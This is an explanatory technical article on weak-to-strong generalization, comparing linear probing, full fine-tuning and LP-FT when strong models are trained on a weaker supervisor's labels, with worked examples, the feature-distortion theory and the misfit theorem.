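# Linear probing versus full fine-tuning of strong models on weak labels

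## Weak labels and the two ways to train on them

Most machine-learning models learn a task from examples that people have labelled, which works because the people mostly know the right answers. They may not know them once models do work that people cannot check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for its supervisors to parse. People would still provide the labels, but some would be wrong. A capable model trained on such labels might learn the task that they imperfectly describe, or it might learn to predict its supervisors' answers, mistakes included. Researchers call the better outcome, in which the model becomes more accurate than its supervisor, weak-to-strong generalization.

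A developer can train a strong model on weak labels by updating every weight (full fine-tuning) or by freezing the model and training a single linear layer on top of it (linear probing). The choice may affect the outcome, because freezing the model limits its ability to reproduce errors in the labels but also its ability to learn the task.

### The experiment in three steps

Ideally, researchers would test how people supervise a model more capable than they are, but nobody could score that experiment because the people lack the correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) proposed a substitute. A small language model stands in for the people and a larger one for the more capable model, on a task for which the researchers have correct labels.

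1. The researchers train the small model on correct labels for one half of a dataset. This is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on the other half are the weak labels.
2. They train the larger model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone.
3. They train a fresh copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done with perfect supervision.

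The split in step 1 matters because the supervisor could repeat memorised correct labels on examples from its own training half, which would give the student better supervision than a weak model can really provide. Burns and colleagues also kept related examples, such as several questions about one passage, in the same half. They turned each of their 22 language datasets into a choice between two classes of equal size, so guessing scores 50%. The weak labels were probabilities, which distinguished confident answers from uncertain ones.

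According to the 2023 paper, a student trained to match weak labels may do better than imitate its supervisor because it doesn't have to learn the task from those labels. Pretraining on large amounts of text has probably given it most of what the task requires, and the labels only have to point to the right ability. When GPT-4 was fully fine-tuned on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, it typically closed about half of the accuracy gap on the language tasks. Students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two responses a human labeller prefers.

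### Which weights move

A pretrained network turns an input into a long list of numbers, its features, and a final linear layer, the head, turns the features into a prediction. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write this as

$$f(x) = v^\top g_B(x),$$

where $g_B(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, $B$ stands for all the weights that produce them, and $v$ is the head. In a two-class task the head is a weighted sum of the features, and the answer depends on whether the sum falls above or below a threshold. A language model arrives with a different final layer, one that scores every token in its vocabulary. Burns and colleagues replaced that layer with a two-output head, which they started from the model's existing weights for the tokens "0" and "1".

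Linear probing keeps $B$ at its pretrained value and trains only $v$, which is about four thousand numbers for a model with eight billion weights and 4,096 features. Full fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained $B$ and trains $B$ and $v$ together, so the features change while the head is still being fitted to them. LP-FT first trains a probe, then fine-tunes $B$ and $v$ together, starting from the probe's head. Kumar and colleagues recommend LP-FT as a remedy for feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the features along directions that the training data cover and leaves the other directions as they were. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), lies between probing and full fine-tuning because it freezes the pretrained weights but trains small low-rank matrices added to each layer.

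"Fine-tuned" does not always mean fully fine-tuned. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with Llama 3 8B as the student, it fine-tuned its students with rank-8 LoRA adapters. These let the students' features change, but much less freely than full fine-tuning does.

A probe cannot add information to the model's features. If a probe trained on weak labels beats its supervisor, the frozen features must already have contained the relevant information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This does happen, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites the OpenAI experiments as a demonstration that weak labels can elicit a strong model's abilities even while its features stay fixed.

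### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues score a student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test examples, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. PGR would be 1 if the student matched the ceiling, and 0 if it imitated its supervisor perfectly, because it would then be only as accurate as the supervisor.

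PGR can be misleading when comparing a probe with full fine-tuning, because each method has its own ceiling. Suppose again that the supervisor is 60% accurate. A probe reaches 70% accuracy when trained on the weak labels and 72% when trained on correct ones, for a PGR of 0.83. A fully fine-tuned student reaches 74% and 82%, for a PGR of 0.64. The probe has the higher PGR but is four points less accurate when both are trained on weak labels. Against the fine-tuned ceiling of 82%, the probe's PGR would be only 0.45. A probe can have a high PGR simply because probes are not very accurate on that task even with perfect labels.

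*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) still uses PGR to compare methods. In its experiments, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base on judging which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 in five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within the noise. A method that works on one pair of models and one dataset may depend on something peculiar to them, and this is as true of probes as of the agents' methods.

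### Agreement, and what it says about copying

PGR gives the size of the improvement and says nothing about which errors remain. For that, Burns and colleagues also measure agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Take a two-class task on which the supervisor is right 70% of the time. The student agrees with it on 90% of the cases where it is right and on 60% of the cases where it is wrong. Out of 100 test examples:

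| | Student agrees | Student disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (70) | 63, student right | 7, student wrong |
| Supervisor wrong (30) | 18, student wrong | 12, student right |

The student's accuracy is 63 + 12 = 75%, and its agreement with the supervisor is 63 + 18 = 81%. It corrects 12 of the supervisor's errors and adds 7 of its own, for a net gain of five points. Accuracy alone doesn't show that 18 of the student's 25 errors are also the supervisor's.

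With two classes, a student's agreement with its supervisor exceeds the student's accuracy exactly when the student shares more than half of the supervisor's errors. Agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy when the shared errors outnumber the errors that only the student makes. Burns and colleagues often found that their fine-tuned students agreed with the supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right.

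Two models will agree on some examples by chance, and on more when both are accurate. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) calculate the agreement expected from two models with independent errors by adding the product of their accuracies to the product of their error rates. Here that gives 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60, so the observed 81% is 21 percentage points above chance. Their measure, error consistency, divides this excess by the largest possible excess, which gives 0.21 / 0.40, or about 0.53. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend the measure to use the models' probabilities and apply it to weak-to-strong training.

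A student can share more errors with its supervisor than chance predicts without having copied them, because some inputs are hard for every model. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers of very different designs made remarkably consistent errors, though none had learned from another's predictions. The ceiling model is a fairer control than chance because it has never seen a weak label. If it also makes 10 of the supervisor's 30 errors, then about 8 of the student's 18 shared errors come from the weak labels, and the other 10 would probably have occurred anyway. The same control works for a probe, as long as the ceiling is also a probe.

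### The hypothesis and its rival

A probe can output only a weighted sum of the frozen features, so it can reproduce errors in the weak labels on new examples only as far as such a sum can express them. A fully fine-tuned student can build new features, including ones that predict where the supervisor is wrong. The hypothesis is that a probe copies fewer of the supervisor's errors than a fully fine-tuned student trained on the same weak labels.

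The rival hypothesis is that the correct answer, like the errors, is not a weighted sum of the frozen features. The probe would then fail to learn part of the task as well as the errors, and it may lose more accuracy than it gains. This is plausible because OpenAI's probes, when trained on correct labels, averaged 72% on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put both effects into one equation. Let $f$ be the truth, let $f + e$ be the supervisor's labels, so that $e$ is the supervisor's error, and let $P$ turn any function into its best approximation by a weighted sum of the frozen features. For a probe with squared loss and unlimited weakly labelled examples,

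$$\text{student's error} = \lVert f - Pf \rVert^2 + \lVert Pe \rVert^2,$$

where the double bars with the exponent denote a mean square over inputs. The term $\lVert f - Pf \rVert^2$ is the part of the truth that the features cannot express, which is the rival's cost. The term $\lVert Pe \rVert^2$ is the part of the supervisor's error that they can express, and the probe inherits all of it. The rest of the supervisor's error disappears. So the probe beats its supervisor when the error it filters out is larger than the truth it loses.

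A toy example shows how much the result can vary. Let the features be two independent numbers, $u$ and $v$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. No weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ is correlated with their product $uv$. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.25 in every row below. The last column describes a student that can build the product as a new feature and trains until it fits the weak labels exactly.

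| Truth | Weak labels | Probe's error | Flexible student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $u + \tfrac12 uv$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| $u$ | $u + \tfrac12 v$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $uv$ | $uv + \tfrac12 u$ | 1.25 | 0.25 |

In the top row, the probe cannot express the supervisor's error and recovers the truth perfectly. In the middle row, it can express the error, so freezing the student's features gains nothing. In the bottom row, it fails to capture the truth, reproduces the error, and ends up five times worse than its supervisor. Which row applies depends on how well the student's features can express the truth and the errors, and can't be predicted from the supervisor's accuracy.

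The last column overstates how much copying to expect from real fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues note that unlimited data would lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of 0, but they trained their students on finite data, with two passes over it in the language tasks. A student that could learn its supervisor's errors may finish training before it does. Li and Cai's equation cannot be used to calculate how much such a student copies, because it requires the trained student to depend linearly on the labels, and nonlinear fine-tuning breaks that condition.

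The two methods may also differ less than their definitions suggest. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) cites earlier findings that the features of large pretrained models often change little during fine-tuning. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) treat fine-tuning in that regime as a linear model too, fitted to features derived from the network's gradients. There is one such gradient for every weight, so the fine-tuned model has far more features than a probe, which usually uses only the final activations. Both students are then linear, and the hypothesis becomes that the probe can express fewer errors because it has fewer features to combine.

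Freezing the strong model's weights may work least well when the weak labels come from humans. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have clear internal representations of human behaviour, because they learn from so much human text, whereas little would have led their own student models to represent the mistakes of a small language model. They call this problem imitation saliency and expect it to make copying the supervisor's mistakes easier than their experiments suggest. If a weighted sum of the features can express human mistakes, a probe will copy them too, and it will still lose accuracy on whatever part of the task its features leave out.

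## Why full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues show that full fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features even when every label is correct, and that the harm appears on inputs unlike the training data. If full fine-tuning on weak labels does the same harm, a linear probe, which keeps the features frozen, has an advantage beyond filtering out any supervisor errors. Their theory only partly supports this, because most of it assumes correct labels and shifted test inputs, whereas a weak supervisor gives wrong labels even on inputs like the training data.

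### Features move only where there are training data

To make fine-tuning simple enough to analyse, Kumar and colleagues replace the deep network with two linear layers:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x.$$

The features are now simply $Bx$, where the matrix $B$ turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features. They have in mind something like 10,000 input dimensions and 100 features. The true answer has the same form, $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, and pretraining has produced a matrix $B_0$ close to $B_\star$. The rows of a matrix $X$ are the training inputs, and $Y$ lists their labels. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for the features is

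$$\nabla_B = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

Because of the $X$ on the right, gradient descent can only add combinations of training inputs to the rows of $B$. If an input $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, and its features $Bu$ keep their pretrained values however long training lasts. Inputs within the span of the training data get new features. The head adapts to these new features but also applies to the unchanged ones, and this mismatch makes feature distortion harmful.

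The head $v$ and the features $B$ also can't change independently. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $vv^\top - BB^\top$ stays constant throughout training. A large change in the head therefore changes the features too. In ordinary fine-tuning, the head usually has to change a lot because it starts at zero or at random values.

### A two-dimensional example

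Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional drawing. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from their paper. Suppose there is one feature, $B = (0.6, 0.8)$, which is already perfect, and the true head is 1. The true answer is then 0.6 for the input $(1, 0)$ and 0.8 for the input $(0, 1)$. The training set contains only $(1, 0)$, with its correct label of 0.6.

A probe solves $0.6v = 0.6$, which gives $v = 1$. It predicts 0.80 on the unseen input $(0, 1)$, which is correct.

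Full fine-tuning from a zero head can change $v$ and the first entry of $B$, written $b$. The second entry stays at 0.8 because the training input has a zero in that position. The conserved quantity is $v^2 - b^2 = 0 - 0.6^2 = -0.36$, and training ends when $vb = 0.6$, which gives $v \approx 0.67$ and $b \approx 0.90$. The model fits its training example perfectly, but on $(0, 1)$ it predicts only $0.67 \times 0.8 \approx 0.53$.

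The feature grew by half on the training inputs, so the head fit the labels after reaching only two thirds of its true value. The feature did not grow on the unseen input $(0, 1)$, so the prediction there was too low. Stopping earlier would not have helped, because that prediction rose from 0 to 0.53 during training and was closest to the correct value of 0.80 at the end.

### A floor under the error

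The main theorem generalises the example. At every moment of fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\; \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

- $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the mean squared error on the out-of-distribution test inputs.
- $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over those inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is its smallest singular value. It is zero if the test inputs have no component at all in some direction.
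- $R_0$ is the set of directions that the pretrained features respond to, and $S^\perp$ is the set of directions missing from the training data. The cosine measures how far the two overlap in the worst case. It is zero if some feature direction lies wholly within the training data.
- $\varphi$ measures how badly the starting head $v_0$ is aligned with the true one, through $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. It is zero for a head that starts at the truth.
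- $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the true function written as a single list of weights, and its length sets the scale.
- $\epsilon$ bounds the distance between the pretrained features and the ideal ones.

The lower bound on the error subtracts $\epsilon$, so worse features lower the bound, although one would expect them to raise it. The bound has this form because Kumar and colleagues could not rule out that the flaws in the features and the distortion happen to cancel, though they consider this very unlikely.

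The proof shows that no point on the fine-tuning path gives correct predictions on both of two kinds of input. In the example, a correct prediction on $(0, 1)$ would require $v = 1$. The conserved quantity would then force $b$ to $\sqrt{1.36} \approx 1.17$, and the model would predict 1.17 on $(1, 0)$, where the correct value is 0.6. If the test inputs vary equally in both directions, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.20 on the error in the example, and the actual error at the end of training is about 0.27. The proof drops constant factors, so the closeness of these two numbers should not be given much weight.

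A probe has no such lower bound on its error. Kumar and colleagues prove that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the probe's out-of-distribution error becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning, no matter when fine-tuning stops. The result requires that the training data be neither perfectly aligned with the feature directions nor perpendicular to them. A little randomness in either the data or the feature directions ensures this.

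On in-distribution inputs, however, full fine-tuning does better than linear probing. If the pretrained features are even slightly imperfect, no linear head on top of them can fit the task exactly, so the probe always has some error. Full fine-tuning can adjust the features to fit the training data perfectly. If there are enough examples to span the training distribution, the fine-tuned model is then also correct on every new input from that distribution.

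LP-FT is meant to combine both advantages. The floor depends on $\varphi$, so a better starting head should lower it, and a probe can find one with little compute. In the example, the probe reaches $v = 1$ with zero training error. Both gradients are then zero, so fine-tuning leaves the prediction on $(0, 1)$ at 0.80. The formal result covers only this case of perfect features, where a probe alone would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues call it a "first cut result" and give no upper bound on LP-FT's error when the features are imperfect.

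### Ten distribution shifts

The experiments used image classifiers, mostly ResNet-50 networks, with a larger vision transformer for ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues trained each model on one kind of image, using the datasets' own labels, and tested it on that kind and on another. They trained one model on sketches and also tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings. They trained another to classify land use in satellite images of North America and also tested it on images of Africa and Europe. In Living-17, a dataset of 17 animal categories, the training images of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, while the test images showed brown bears and polar bears.

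| Accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of 6 datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution, average of 10 datasets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Sketches to other images (DomainNet) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Living-17, unfamiliar subtypes | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning scored two points higher than probing on familiar images and seven points lower on unfamiliar ones. It still beat the probe on two of the ten unfamiliar test sets, CIFAR-10.1, by almost ten points, and ImageNetV2, by 71.5% to 69.7%. The makers of both sets copied the original collection procedure as closely as they could, so their images differ very little from the original ones. A weak-to-strong experiment, in which training and test examples come from the same dataset, resembles these two cases more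 than the other eight.

The probe's advantage also depends on good pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues started from a weaker pretrained network on Living-17, full fine-tuning beat the probe on the unfamiliar animals, 71% to 66%, reversing the earlier ranking.

Kumar et al. (2022) tested this mechanism by measuring how far the features of each Living-17 image moved during training. Full fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution images, while LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. As predicted, in-distribution features moved further in nine of ten such comparisons across five datasets. But under full fine-tuning on Living-17, out-of-distribution features still moved almost 90% as far as in-distribution ones, whereas in the linear model, features outside the span of the training data do not move at all. The difference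 between the two training methods was much larger, at nearly twentyfold.

Ordinary overfitting could also explain why accuracy falls on unfamiliar images, in which case early stopping would fix it. Kumar and colleagues therefore chose the learning rate and stopping point for full fine-tuning using out-of-distribution test accuracy, which a developer normally couldn't do. Fine-tuning's average accuracy on that test data rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probes whose regularisation they chose in the same way. This changed which method scored higher only on the satellite images, where full fine-tuning reached 40.2% and the probe 37.1%.

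### The same argument in language models

A transformer is not a linear map, so the proof does not apply to one directly. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, get around this by treating the network as linear in its weights for small changes around the starting point. This approximation is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Let $g_0(x)$ be the features at the start of fine-tuning, $V_0$ the head, with one row per class, and $\delta_i$ the difference between the label of training example $i$ and the model's predicted probabilities for it. One step of training with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

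$$\text{change in features of } x = \eta \sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i,$$

$$\text{change in output for } x = \eta \sum_i \big[(g_0(x)\cdot g_0(x_i) + 1)\, I + V_0\, \Theta(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top\big]\, \delta_i.$$

The kernel $\Theta(x, x_i)$ measures how strongly a weight update that changes the features of $x_i$ also changes those of $x$. The first term in the brackets is the part of the update from the head and its bias, which is also present in linear probing. The second term comes from changes in the features and is present only in full fine-tuning.

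With linear features, $\Theta(x, x_i)$ is proportional to the inner product of $x$ and $x_i$. It is zero when $x$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, which matches the two-layer model, where features don't change in those directions. In a deep network the kernel is rarely exactly zero, which would explain why the features of unfamiliar Living-17 images moved nearly as far as those of the other images.

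The equations show two reasons why features move less under LP-FT. First, as Kumar and colleagues explained, probing brings the predictions closer to the labels, so the $\delta_i$ are smaller. Second, probing makes the head much larger, because it trains only the head and the usual classification loss keeps rewarding more confident predictions. A larger head can produce the same change in output with a smaller change in features, because $V_0$ appears once in the feature change but twice in the output change that results from it. When Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the norm of its head was about 0.8 at the start and after full fine-tuning, but about 30 after probing. Features moved by 21.2 under full fine-tuning and by 3.3 under LP-FT.

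They also rescaled the head before fine-tuning, and larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. This is better evidence than comparing the two methods alone, because LP-FT runs tend to use smaller learning rates, which would reduce feature changes anyway. A large head worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the same task, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data cut LP-FT's gap to 14 points without affecting its accuracy.

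Less movement did not bring much more accuracy. Tomihari and Sato trained on Amazon reviews and tested on three other collections of text labelled for sentiment:

| Accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | 88.7 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Dynasent | 44.3 | 42.7 | 45.4 |
| SemEval | 52.2 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| SST-5 | 72.5 | 56.8 | 73.8 |

The differences between LP-FT and full fine-tuning are about as large as the variation between training runs. The probe did worse than full fine-tuning on all three shifted datasets, once by almost 16 points, even though its features had not changed. RoBERTa's frozen features probably did not represent sentiment well enough for a linear head to use. So these results don't contradict the distortion theory, which predicts an advantage only when the features are good, but they show that a language model can fail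 to meet that condition. A newer and larger model may well meet it more often.

The kernel account also covers low-rank adaptation, which many weak-to-strong experiments use in place of full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato show that, for linear features, the kernel term that moves features under low-rank adaptation is approximately a constant multiple of the term under full fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation should therefore distort features in a similar pattern, by an amount that depends on its settings. In RoBERTa it moved features by 15.1 on the sentence task, less than full fine-tuning but several times more than LP-FT. The kernel account is based on a single step of linearised training, which may not describe a long fine-tuning run.

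### When the task needs a feature that pretraining left out

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) finds that LP-FT may only postpone the distortion. In their model, the correct answer is a sum of nonlinear units, and pretraining has found all but one of them. A probe can't represent the missing unit, so its error never falls below a certain level. It also learns the wrong weights for the other units, because those weights partly compensate for the missing one. When full fine-tuning begins, the head has to readjust as the new unit forms, and the old features shift as it does.

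They simulated this with 20 known units, one missing unit, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. LP-FT did well for the first few passes over the data and then got worse. To measure distortion, they fitted a new head to the pretraining task and checked how much of the task the features could still express. By this measure, LP-FT ended up distorting the features about as much as full fine-tuning did.

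Training the head much faster than the features worked well, and so did penalising movement of the feature weights away from their pretrained values. In an idealised limit of the first method, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the network learns the missing unit while the others stay fixed. The number of examples needed is proportional to the input dimension and doesn't depend on how many units the network already has. Kumar and colleagues had tried both ideas on Living-17 and found LP-FT better, but the pretrained features there were already good. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, also finds that the relative scale of the layers matters. In simplified linear networks, a smaller initial scale in the earlier layers lets fine-tuning both reuse and refine pretrained features.

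Every method in the simulation except probing eventually brought the training error close to zero. This is harmless or helpful when the labels are correct, but with weak labels it would mean reproducing the supervisor's answers on the training set.

### Wrong labels

The lower bound on full fine-tuning's error holds for any labels, because its proof uses only the directions in which features cannot move and the conserved relation between the head and the features, neither of which depends on $Y$. The guarantees for linear probing and LP-FT require correct labels. Without correct labels, a probe may not find a nearly correct head, and LP-FT may not start from one.

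Suppose that in the two-dimensional example a weak supervisor labels the training input $(1, 0)$ as 0.3, half its true value.

| Method | Final head | Prediction on $(1,0)$, truth 0.6 | Prediction on $(0,1)$, truth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| LP-FT | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 0 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Full fine-tuning, head starts at 1 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

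All four students copy the supervisor's error on the labelled input, but they differ on the unlabelled one. The probe can fit the label only by halving its head, which halves its predictions on every input. LP-FT starts from this halved head, so it has no training error left to correct. Full fine-tuning from a zero head does slightly worse than either on the unlabelled input.

Which method does better depends on the head's initial value. When the head starts at 1, full fine-tuning does much better because it distorts the feature. The first entry of $B$ falls from 0.6 to 0.34 and absorbs most of the error, so the head hardly has to change. The wrong label then mostly affects predictions along the direction of the input it was attached to, whereas frozen features spread the error to unlabelled inputs.

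A pretrained model that can already do a task to some extent could plausibly start with a good head. Kumar and colleagues suggest starting an image model's head from the classifier the model uses before any task training. Burns and colleagues started their language-model heads from the weights for the tokens "0" and "1". Those heads may also have been better than random, though how close they were to the correct weights would vary by task.

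The result changes again when the training data cover every direction, so that test inputs are no longer shifted. Suppose the supervisor labels $(1, 0)$ wrongly as 0.3 and $(0, 1)$ correctly as 0.8. The probe cannot fit both labels. Its best-fitting head is 0.82, which gives predictions of 0.49 and 0.66. This removes most of the supervisor's error on the first input and adds a smaller error on the second, so the total squared error is 0.03, compared with the supervisor's 0.09. Full fine-tuning fits both labels exactly from any of the starting heads above, so it reproduces the supervisor's error.

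LP-FT also ends at 0.3 and 0.8 if it runs to convergence. After the probing stage, the only remaining training error is the probe's disagreement with the supervisor. Fine-tuning then removes that disagreement, even where the probe was closer to the truth than the supervisor. The kernel equations suggest that real networks behave similarly, since the $\delta_i$ that drive feature change are largest where the model and its labels disagree. Stopping the second stage early might keep some of the benefit. Experiments that run LP-FT on weak labels and on human labelling mistakes test this.

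When unshifted test inputs lie within the span of a large training set, they have no component outside it, so $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ and the lower bound are both zero. Distortion therefore gives little reason to expect a probe to outperform full fine-tuning in the standard weak-to-strong experiment, and Burns and colleagues got better results from full fine-tuning than from probes. A probe would have to win there by filtering out errors in the weak labels.

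Distortion matters again when the weakly labelled set is very small, because new inputs from the same source may then fall outside the span of the labelled inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier image experiments in which linear probing could do better with very few examples, although full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. Distortion would also matter if people labelled only the cases they could check and a developer then used the model on cases those people couldn't check, because that is a distribution shift. The labels might still contain errors.

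*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) comes closer to this combination than the original theory. It extends the two-layer analysis to many clients who each adapt a shared model to their own data, and it lets both the inputs and the labeling rule differ between clients. One client's labels can then mislead the model about other clients' tasks, much as a weak supervisor's labels can mislead it about the truth. In that analysis, LP-FT outperforms full fine-tuning on performance across all clients. Unlike a weak supervisor's mistakes, though, each client's labels are correct for its own task.

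## What theory says frozen features filter out of weak labels

When test inputs resemble the training data, a linear probe can beat full fine-tuning only by filtering out the supervisor's errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a probe filters them out if its features can express the correct answer. The probe's squared error is then lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, the distance between the probe's predictions and the weak labels. A student flexible enough to reproduce every weak label has no misfit, so the theorem guarantees it no improvement. It may still improve on its supervisor for other reasons, several of which theorists have since worked out.

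### The misfit theorem

Let $f$ be the correct answer as a function of the input, $w$ the supervisor's labels and $s$ the trained student. Training picks $s$ from a set of functions $V$, which for a probe contains every weighted sum of the frozen features. With double bars again denoting a mean square over inputs, the theorem is

$$\lVert s-f\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert w-f\rVert^2 - \lVert s-w\rVert^2.$$

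The left side is the student's error, and the right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

The proof treats functions as points in space. Training finds the point of $V$ nearest to $w$. Now move from $s$ a small fraction $t$ of the way towards $f$. The new point still lies in $V$, so it cannot be nearer to $w$ than $s$ is:

$$\lVert s+t(f-s)-w\rVert^2 \ge \lVert s-w\rVert^2.$$

Expanding the left side, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves $\langle f-s,\, s-w\rangle \ge 0$, where the brackets denote the average product over inputs. The triangle with corners $f$, $s$ and $w$ therefore has an angle of at least 90 degrees at $s$, so the squared length of the opposite side, which is the supervisor's error, is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. For a probe with no limit on its weights, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. This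 equality is the special case of Li and Cai's equation in which the features can represent the truth exactly.

The proof makes four assumptions about the student and the task but none about the supervisor, whose errors may be random or systematic.

The set $V$ must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. Linear heads satisfy this, because averaging two heads gives another head. Fully fine-tuned networks generally don't, because the average of two networks' outputs is usually a function that no single network of that size computes. In simulations, Charikar and colleagues also tried non-convex sets, by passing the head's output through a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function. The gain still matched the misfit, but these students also had frozen features.

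The truth must also lie in $V$, an assumption that the rival hypothesis contradicts. Training must find the exact minimum of the loss over the whole input distribution, as if the student had unlimited weak labels. Finally, the loss must be squared error.

A second theorem relaxes the assumptions about the truth and the amount of data. Suppose the best function in $V$ still has error $\varepsilon$, the student sees $n$ weak labels, and all the functions are bounded. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the inequality then holds with three terms added to the right side:

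$$O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\big((C/n)^{1/4}\big) + O\big((\log(1/\delta)/n)^{1/4}\big),$$

where $C$ measures the complexity of $V$. These terms shrink slowly. Halving the last two takes sixteen times as many weak labels, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 adds a term of order 0.1.

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose each input consists of three independent numbers with mean zero and variance one, and the student's frozen features are the first two. The weak labels are a weighted sum of all three numbers, with weights (1, 0.5, 0.5). A probe with enough data learns the weights (1, 0.5, 0) because it cannot use the third number, while a fully flexible student learns (1, 0.5, 0.5).

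| Truth | Supervisor's error | Probe's misfit | Probe's error | Flexible student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.34 |

In the first row, a linear probe on the frozen features can represent the truth exactly. The supervisor makes two errors of equal size. The probe copies the error on the second number and filters out the error on the third, and its gain of 0.25 equals its misfit. The flexible student copies both errors.

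In the second row, the third number matters, but the supervisor gives it too little weight and the probe gives it none. Even a probe trained on correct labels would have an error of 0.64, worse than the supervisor's 0.34, so no choice of training labels could make the probe the better model here. The second theorem still holds, but with the constants from its proof, it guarantees only that the probe's error is below about 3.1.

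The weak labels, the trained probe and the misfit are the same in both rows, so a developer who has only weak labels cannot tell from the misfit whether the probe removed an error or part of the truth. In this example, the probe beats its supervisor only if the true weight on the third number is below 0.25, half the supervisor's weight.

### How closely gain follows misfit

Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem by training linear heads on fixed features. In simulations, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. When they reversed the roles, giving the student the worse features, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost relative to its supervisor.

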